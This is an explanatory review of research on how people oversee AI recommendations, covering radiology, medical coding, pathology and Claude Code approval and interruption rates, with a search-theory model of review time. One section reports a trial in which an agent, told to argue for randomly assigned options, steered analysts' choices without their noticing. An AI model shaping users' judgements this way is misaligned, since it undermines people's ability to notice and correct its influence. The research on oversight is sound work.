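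A later analysis of 140 of these radiologists tested which traits predicted who would become more accurate with AI. It covered 15 diagnostic tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung or a broken rib. Some radiologists improved with the AI and others got worse. The improvement did not differ significantly between radiologists with more than six years of experience and those with less, between chest specialists and others, or between those who had used AI tools before and those who had not.

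Unaided skill did not reliably predict the improvement either. The analysts measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but false association appeared. To see how this can happen, suppose a radiologist who is usually right 90% of the time has a bad day and scores 84% without AI. If she then scores her usual 90% with AI, she appears to be a weak reader who gained six points, even if the AI did not help her.

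*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and added another trait, calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated with an average confidence of 90%, but overconfident at 98%.

On average, AI raised the radiologists' accuracy by only about half a percentage point, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Martin compared radiologists who differed by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation within the group:

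- Among equally well calibrated radiologists, the more accurate ones gained about 0.7 points less from AI.
- Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated ones gained about 0.5 points more.

These differences are small in absolute terms, but about as large as the average benefit of the AI. They also agree with the results of *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), in which members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21. The participants who gained most from AI were those who had low ability and knew it.

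The calibration result is not very robust. When Martin restricted the analysis to a list of 140 radiologists supplied with the earlier study's code, both associations had the same direction but neither was statistically significant.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In the mammography and aneurysm experiments, experienced readers coped much better with the AI's errors. The chest X-ray results do not contradict this, because they measure how much each radiologist gained from AI across all cases, whether its advice was right or wrong. Two radiologists can gain the same amount overall but differ greatly in how well they resist the AI's errors.

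Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. With its help, a novice gets ten more of those 80 right, but its wrong advice leads her to miss ten of the other 20 that she would have gotten right alone. An expert gains two correct answers and loses two. Both reviewers' total scores stay the same, even though the expert resisted the wrong advice far better.

Serious AI errors were also rare in the chest X-ray data, so they had little effect on the averages. In the analysis of 140 radiologists, the AI's estimate was within 20 percentage points of the experts' answer in about 176,000 assessments, and more than 80 points away in only 371. In those 371, the radiologists' estimates were on average almost 17 points further from the experts' answer with AI than without it. Serious AI errors could clearly mislead practising professionals, but the comparison by years of experience did not focus on these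 cases.

The range of experience among participants matters too. The least experienced readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments had only a few months of experience with that kind of work. The 140 participants in the chest X-ray experiment were already working radiologists, and half had more than six years of experience. If people learn most of what they need to catch errors in their first year or two, comparing a radiologist who has four years of experience with one who has twelve would miss that early improvement.

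The mammography and aneurysm experiments each had at most five very experienced readers. The chest X-ray study provides much stronger evidence about radiologists in general, but on a different question.

The type of advice may also matter. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an experiment in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with advice from a large language model. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect readers against wrong advice that comes with a persuasive rationale. Experts can check the reasoning in a written rationale, which a bare probability doesn't provide.

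### Too little weight on good advice

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also gained less from the AI's good predictions than they could have. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability of a finding to a randomly chosen patient who has it than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The AI alone scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates would have scored 0.88.

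On average, giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not bring their estimates significantly closer to the experts' answer. The radiologists did use the predictions, since the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18%. About 60% of them had used AI for radiology before, according to an earlier version of the paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023).

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. The calculation uses odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds, so a clue that is nine times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it turns odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the radiologists' behaviour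 then fits a simple formula:

log odds with AI = 0.26 × (strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (log odds without AI)

An ideal reasoner would give both her own reading and the AI's evidence a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading almost full weight, but the AI's evidence only about a quarter. If a radiologist thought a finding was as likely as not, and the AI supplied new evidence favoring it by 9 to 1, she should become 90% sure of it. With a weight of 0.26, she would reach only 64%.

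This is under-reliance, but it cannot explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists worse. If their only mistake had been to give good evidence too little weight, their assessments would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough, and the AI would have helped a little. Instead, it made them less accurate when its prediction was uncertain and when they had been confident on their own that a finding was absent.

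### Counting the same shadow twice

The second mistake was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

For example, suppose that 20% of patients like this one have a certain finding. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else relevant, and it also reports 50%.

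The AI's report adds no new information, so her estimate should stay at 50%. If she treats the report as a second, independent clue, she counts the same shadow twice, multiplying the odds by four again and arriving at 80%.

Double counting can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI detects the shadow and also something reassuring that she missed, and reports 30%. If the AI has used everything she saw and more, she should lower her estimate to 30%. But 30% is higher than the 20% she would expect for such a patient before looking at the X-ray, so if she treats the report as a separate clue, it seems to favour the finding and she raises her estimate to 63%.

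| AI's prediction | Correct answer | If she counts the shadow twice | If she also gives the AI a weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 30% | 30% | 63% | 53% |

The last column combines the two mistakes. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting, but the radiologist's estimate still rises when it should stay the same or fall. A radiologist who orders a follow-up whenever the probability exceeds 50% would order one in both cases, though neither patient's correct probability is above 50%.

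The experimental data fit this account. Agarwal and colleagues divided the radiologists' unaided assessments into three groups, according to what double counting should do to them:

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the experts' answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 0.095 closer |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | 0.032 further away |
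| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 0.042 further away |

The distances are on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains and losses almost cancel out when weighted by group size, so the AI appeared to have no effect on average.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely. Fear of being sued over a missed disease would not explain this, though it might have led them to raise their estimates whenever the AI detected a finding. The formula describes an average, and individuals varied. On the two main findings in the study, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI.

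### Dividing cases between people and AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance, because the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence badly. Radiologists with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse than unassisted radiologists when it was uncertain. The assistance also did not save them time.

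The best division of work between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed finding costs compared with a radiologist's time, which the researchers priced at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a clouded area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are extremely costly, a radiologist should take part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

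When the AI decides alone, nobody catches its errors. The argument for accepting this is that a radiologist using AI on those cases would have made more mistakes than she corrected. This holds on average across many patients, so a hospital may still want a person to look for rare and dangerous failures.

The conclusion also depends on the radiologists continuing to make the same two mistakes. The researchers calculate that if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists working with AI. The researchers analysed one finding at a time and used an AI system from 2019 that took only the X-ray as input. A newer system that also used the patient's history would rely on more of the same evidence as the radiologist, which could increase the risk of double counting.

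### Medical coders with more practice and more seniority

A field study of medical coders suggests that practice at a task and seniority can have opposite effects on how much people gain from AI. In the United States, coders read patients' medical charts and record conditions such as diabetes as standard codes, which insurers use to adjust payments. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Healthcare Quality and Efficiency* (Wang, 2020) describes an AI tool that highlights sentences in a chart that may justify a code, and the coder decides whether each one does.

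The company gave the tool to 80 coders, while 468 others worked without it. The two groups coded more than 1.2 million charts in about a year. After allowing for differences between coders and charts, Wang estimates that the tool saved 1.62 minutes per chart, or about 11%. Managers chose the 80 coders to cover all levels of seniority rather than at random, so other differences between the groups may have influenced the result.

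Junior coders gained more from the tool than senior coders did. Wang had thought senior coders might benefit more because they could better judge its suggestions, but they resisted it and had little trust in it.

In *Friend or Foe?*, the published version of the study, Wang, Gao and Agarwal separate two kinds of experience. They found that coders who had done more of the specific task gained more from the AI, while more senior coders gained less. They attribute the second result to lower trust, not to seniority itself, and the lower trust probably arose from the senior coders' broader responsibilities. A company that recorded only years of service could miss the benefit of practice, because the two effects are opposite.

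The study measured speed, however, and provides little evidence about who caught the tool's errors. About 70% of the tool's highlights were false alarms, and it missed roughly 5% of the valid codes. A senior coder who distrusted it might have checked every highlight and then read the rest of the chart for missed conditions, which would have saved her less time but might have caught more errors. The company required all coders to maintain at least 90% accuracy and reviewed a sample of their work, but we can't tell from this which coders caught the most wrong suggestions.

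### When skilled people are misled

Highly skilled people can also lose accuracy by using a machine. An early example comes from computer aids that marked suspicious areas on mammograms before modern AI. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment with 50 readers that had found no significant effect on average. With the aid, the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most skilled readers' rate for the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points.

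One possible reason is that the best readers searched less thoroughly when the aid had marked nothing, and so missed cancers they could have found themselves. Less skilled readers would have missed many of those cancers anyway, so a less thorough search would have made less difference to their results. The drop was measured in six readers and 15 cancers, so its size is very uncertain.

Goulas and colleagues (2026) found that education experts could also be swayed by AI. They corrected overly harsh scores less fully when the scores were labelled as coming from AI. A log that recorded only whether a reviewer had changed the score would show such a partial correction as a successful catch.

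## Do reviewers learn from use when to doubt a system?

As reviewers use a system, they can learn where it errs and so catch a larger share of its errors. But experience can also lower that share, because reviewers learn that checking usually finds nothing.

A radiologist can learn where a haemorrhage detector errs only if she finds out which of its recommendations were wrong. She may find out from a later scan, or recognise an error herself during the review. Her skill at reading scans therefore helps her learn about the tool, but only from the errors she catches.

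A reviewer doesn't need feedback to learn that checking is rarely worthwhile, because whenever she checks a recommendation and agrees with it, she has spent time without changing the decision.

### How a good record discourages checking

Suppose a tool is wrong on 5 of every 100 recommendations. A reviewer who checks them all and catches 60% of the errors will find three. A weaker reviewer who catches 20% will find one, and if she judges the tool by the errors she notices, she will think it is 99% accurate. She may then decide to check only every other recommendation, in which case she will find one error in 200 and the tool will seem to have improved.

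Checking less can be sensible. If each check takes a minute and only one recommendation in 100 turns out to be wrong, finding an error takes about 100 minutes, and some errors are not worth that much time. The weaker reviewer's mistake is estimating the error rate from a count that misses four out of five errors.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes a similar loss of attention among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before each such action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone does not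 prove fatigue, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that an attentive user would approve too.

### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

Even immediate feedback may not teach people that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

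The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

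| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug** | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug** | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the AI's labels when they chose whom to treat, and they still believed the labels after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. They also withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "less sensitive", so about seven fewer patients recovered per physician.

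The physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. With the effective drug, at these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, entirely because the physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often. To discover this, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

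The average physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. The average rating of 69.5 for this group is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Physicians who ignored recovery without treatment would give a similar rating, although the averages cannot prove that they reasoned this way. They had better evidence when the drug was useless, because the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 would have recovered anyway.

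The physicians had an average of 13.1 years of professional experience in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second. Vinas and colleagues do not report whether the more experienced physicians did better. In their earlier study, members of the public made the same mistakes as the physicians. Medical training therefore gave no obvious protection, but the disease was invented, so the physicians had no relevant knowledge to apply.

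The physicians had some good reasons to follow the AI. Nobody told them that it was untested, and doctors learn to treat established classifications as authoritative. The treatment rates also include the first few patients, when following the labels was reasonable. The final ratings are harder to defend, since by then each physician had seen all 60 outcomes. Feedback in a hospital is usually slower and less clear. In another experiment, physicians failed to report an AI that was getting worse.

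### A little knowledge of AI

General knowledge of AI is another form of tool experience, and reliance may not rise or fall steadily with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) proposed that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

They tested this with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then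 received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

To measure background in AI, they combined familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI), experience (such as programming or using AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). They then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer after advice from an AI:

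| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Switching was most common among people with roughly average background, but the average was low. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, so the estimates for the highest levels are based on relatively few people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, but background is also correlated with other traits, and the researchers could control for only some of these.

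A switch may be a good or a bad decision, so these rates do not measure automation bias. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn also compared switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that made a right answer wrong. Corrections made up about 50% of these switches among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow its advice. But this percentage is not a catch rate, because it leaves out everyone who kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

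The participants also had little chance to learn about this AI, because they received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any advice appeared. The study therefore concerns how people approach a new system, and working with one for a year may have a different effect.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new users of Claude Code with people who had used it for months. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without their approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and those with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

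More automatic approval does not necessarily mean less oversight. Someone who approves 100 actions without reading them oversees the agent less than someone who lets it run, follows its progress and stops it when it goes wrong. The experienced users may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

But the higher interruption rate does not prove that they were watching more closely. Users who have turned on automatic approval have more need to interrupt, because they can't refuse a bad action before it starts. To take invented figures, suppose people interrupt 1% of the time when they approve each action and 21% of the time when they don't. If the share of sessions with automatic approval rose from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% without any change in how closely people watched.

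The comparison has other limits:

- The approval and interruption rates do not show how many mistakes the agent made or how many of them users missed, which studies of software review measure more directly.
- The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were also exceptionally heavy users.
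- People who distrusted the agent may have given up early, which would raise the share of trusting users among those who remained even if no individual changed.
- The default setting required approval for every action. Some users may have wanted more automation from the start and needed time to change it.

Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer approval requests the default on several plans, so an automatic session is no longer good evidence that the user chose to trust the agent. Anthropic reports that this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

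In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they completed less as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more. Still, the result fits the view that task experience helps people question an agent's work.

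### Influence on choices with no wrong answer

Reviewers can learn to doubt a system only if they notice when it has influenced them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports a randomised trial on this. Fifty analysts trained in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme and had to recommend whether to expand or end it.

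Each analyst made four choices: whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, which statistical method to use, which farms to include, and how much weight to give large farms. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option.

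The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but the agent influenced fewer of their choices than that. Its option was picked by a coin flip, so an analyst who ignored it would still match it half the time. If analysts followed the agent on a share *d* of choices and decided independently on the rest, they would match it on *d* + (1 − *d*) ÷ 2 of them. Setting this equal to 86% gives *d* = 72%, which agrees with the 72-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated.

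Both options were defensible on every choice, so the 86% measures influence, not missed errors. An analyst with no strong view could reasonably take the agent's suggestion. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. On 77% of the choices, the agent had stated its preference before the analyst took any position.

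The choices also affected the conclusion, because the cooperative wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% and a different method could put the estimate above or below that. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

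When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who left out the agent were not necessarily denying its influence, since a statistical answer is a natural response to being asked why a method is suitable. But a reader of those answers would have little idea how much the agent had shaped the analysis.

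Experience does not seem to make people more aware of what influences their judgement. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years in the job, were swayed as much as the students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

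The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence in Anthropic's study. With only 50 analysts, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The analysts were also new to farming, and KIberblick notes that almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis.

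Following the agent may even have improved their work. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. But the comparison is weak, because only 11 analysts worked without AI and they had chosen to do so.

Outside an experiment, nobody randomly varies the agent's preferences from one user to the next. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers did not assign it a preference. An analyst who seeks a second opinion from a colleague using the same agent may therefore get the same preferences again, and take the agreement as a reason to trust those preferences.

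## How does review time affect the chance of finding an error?

Reviewers who can recognise an error are more likely to find it if they search for longer, because they are more likely to look in the right place. Each extra minute raises their chance of finding it by less than the one before, and some reviewers need far more time than others.

### A model of searching

Suppose a document contains one error, and a reviewer who has not found it yet has the same chance of finding it in every minute. If she takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it, her chance of finding it in any short stretch of *t* minutes is about *t* ÷ κ.

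Now divide *V* minutes of checking into *n* short stretches. She misses the error only if she misses it in every stretch, which has a probability of (1 − *V*/*n*κ)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−*V*/κ). Her chance of finding the error within *V* minutes is therefore:

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

The reviewer's chance of finding the error is 63% after κ minutes, 86% after 2κ and 95% after 3κ. The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies it to people checking AI-drafted work.

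The formula implies that a reviewer with enough time will find every error. But a junior doctor who cannot tell calcium from blood may look straight at a false alarm and accept it, however long she has. A simple way to allow for this, which Lijo's model does not include, is to multiply by a ceiling *b*, the share of errors that the reviewer would recognise if she had unlimited time:

catch rate = *b* × (1 − e^(−*V*/κ))

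In a hypothetical example, an expert can recognise 95% of errors and needs three minutes on average to find one of them. A novice can recognise 70% and needs eight minutes on average.

| Time spent checking | Expert (κ = 3, *b* = 0.95) | Novice (κ = 8, *b* = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 70% | 28% |
| 12 minutes | 93% | 54% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 68% |

The novice's chance of finding an error never rises above 70%, which the expert reaches in four minutes. Beyond 12 minutes, one more minute adds about half a percentage point to the expert's chance and nearly two to the novice's.

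Radiologists divide their mistakes in a similar way. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% are perceptual errors, in which the radiologist misses an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. The other 20–40% are cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees the abnormality but misinterprets it. More time should help mainly with perceptual errors.

Those figures describe people reading scans, and a machine's recommendation changes the task. If the tool has highlighted a bright patch, the radiologist does not have to find it, and her chance of rejecting a false alarm depends mostly on whether she can recognise calcium. If the tool has missed a bleed, she has to search the whole scan, so time matters more.

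### How much checking is worthwhile?

Checking also takes time, so a reviewer should stop when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute. Lijo measures all losses in minutes. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. An error the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one she misses takes up *c* minutes of somebody's time later.

After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the next minute reveals an error is about *q* × e^(−*V*/κ) ÷ κ. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute is worth spending as long as the chance multiplied by the saving is more than one minute. At the very start, when *V* is zero, this is true only if the error rate is above a threshold, which Lijo calls *q*†:

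*q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Above that threshold, the best checking time is:

*V* = κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†)

Suppose errors take five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. If 5% do, the best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9), or about nine minutes per draft.

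| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

In the first three rows, the machine's error rate falls by a factor of twenty, but the number of missed errors stays the same because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time. Her catch rate falls from 96% to 15%. An employer might see this as growing complacency, although she is making the best trade-off between review time and missed errors.

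### The cost of trusting the machine too much

This calculation only works if the reviewer knows how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, but she believes it is 0.5%. That is below the threshold, so she does not check at all, and 50 errors per 1,000 drafts get through instead of 8.5.

If the machine's true error rate is 20% and a reviewer believes it is 2%, she still checks each draft, but for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8. She misses 85 errors per 1,000 drafts, ten times as many as she would if she knew the true rate. She saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but the extra missed errors leave the organisation about 33 minutes per draft worse off overall. A reviewer who made the opposite mistake, and thought the machine was wrong ten times as often as it was, would waste only about seven minutes per draft.

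The weaker reviewer in the earlier example noticed only a fifth of a machine's errors, so she mistook an error rate of 5% for 1%. By this formula, she would check each draft for about 50 seconds. At that speed she catches 15% of the errors, so she sees one in only 0.76% of drafts. This is below the threshold of 0.85%, so she concludes that she can stop checking.

Lijo tested how too much trust affects AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, reviewed 40 short briefs, each with nine financial figures it could look up in company filings. Of these briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. The model let no wrong figures through when Lijo told it the true rate. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

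The instructions gave the model the cost of each lookup and each missed error. At those costs, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error, so a model using an estimate of 3% was right to skip it. The test shows that a false error rate can mislead a reviewer even when its calculations are correct. Human reviewers seldom have such clear instructions and may react differently.

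### Where the formulas fail

The exact numbers hold only if the chance of finding an error is the same in every minute. But someone who checks nine figures in order has nothing left to find once she finishes. In Lijo's test, a reviewer that looked up all nine figures caught every planted error, so the steady 8.5 misses per 1,000 drafts in the table would not apply. Lijo also ran the calculation with other search patterns, and the logarithmic rule for the best checking time no longer held. With any pattern, though, a reviewer who trusts the machine more never checks for longer or misses fewer errors.

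The model also leaves out false rejections, which can be harmful when a doctor overrides a correct diagnosis. And it assumes each draft has at most one important error.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer cares about all the time lost to a missed error, although that time is often someone else's. If she acts as though a miss wastes 60 minutes instead of 600, her threshold for checking rises from an error rate of 0.85% to 10%, so she will not check a machine that is wrong 5% of the time.

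Finally, an organisation has to estimate the error rate before it can safely skip checking drafts. Lijo calculates that it would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In the model, review time affects only how much a reviewer can search. Time pressure might also make reviewers defer more to the automated recommendation, even when they have seen enough to disagree with it.

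In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of review time on 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown for each image. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
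|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct first judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 estimates | 19 of 280 estimates |
| Average error in those 19 cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average weight given to the AI's figure, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert started on the right side of the 25% cut-off and then followed the AI to the wrong side. The 7% is a share of all estimates, so wrong advice overturned a larger share of the correct judgements it could have affected.

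The AI also led experts to move their estimates from the wrong side of the cut-off to the correct side in 29 cases. Overall, these changes made the decisions that matter for DNA sequencing slightly worse, even though the AI made the estimates more accurate on average.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the countdown did not make overturned judgements more common, but the resulting errors were about eight points larger. This difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The evidence that experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure is stronger, because it draws on nearly all of the estimates and the difference was statistically significant. The weight also rose among the overturned judgements alone,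 from 0.58 to 0.65, but there were few of them.

The experiment has no group that made the second estimate without AI. Pathologists often disagree about these images, and some of the 38 experts' changes might have happened anyway, particularly when the first estimate was close to 25%.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The weight they gave its advice was about 0.06 lower with each step up the four experience bands, which ran from under five years to over 15. But this figure combines good and bad advice, so it does not show that experienced participants caught more of the AI's errors. Only two participants had less than five years of experience.

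*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of the experiment, examines cases where the AI's wrong figure was close to the expert's own wrong estimate. Experts followed the AI more closely when it seemed to confirm their mistake. The countdown weakened this tendency, although time pressure might have been expected to strengthen it.

A countdown on each image also differs from the time pressure in a real laboratory, where pathologists can spend longer on difficult samples and hurry through easy ones. Pathologists normally make these estimates at a glance, so the ten-second limit may not have restricted them much.

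### Does time pressure increase reliance on the machine?

In other experiments, time pressure has increased reliance on automated recommendations, reduced it or left it unchanged, partly because researchers used very different tasks and time limits.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that more time helps people catch errors. The researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The workers first practised on 15 students, with feedback, and were told that the AI was 85% accurate.

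In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in random order, and could not move on early. The only answers were "pass" and "fail", so workers who disagreed with a reversed prediction had caught the error. They did so 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25.

On the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the time limit, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general.

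These results also give a rough test of the search model. Without a ceiling, a reviewer who catches 48% of errors in 10 seconds should catch about 80% in 25 seconds. The workers caught 67%, which would fit a ceiling of about 71% and a κ of nine seconds. But each percentage comes from only 94 decisions, so the gap may be partly chance. Some workers also decided before the time ran out, so the last few seconds could not have helped them.

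Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were short of time. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened their results when it was not. People are usually less accurate when they hurry, so deferring to a reliable aid is more likely to help.

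Time pressure can also lower the catch rate without changing people's attitude to the machine. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. The participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse so the researchers could measure how much they searched. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other five. For half of the bags, an aid with 85% accuracy indicated whether there was a weapon.

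The group with five seconds judged 83.7% of bags correctly, compared with 90.4% for the group with ten. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. When a bag contained no weapon, the faster group searched less of it before declaring it safe.

The faster group did not rely on the aid any more than the slower group did. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments put people under much greater time pressure, which perhaps left them little choice but to follow the aid. Their own participants also had good reason not to follow it, since they were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

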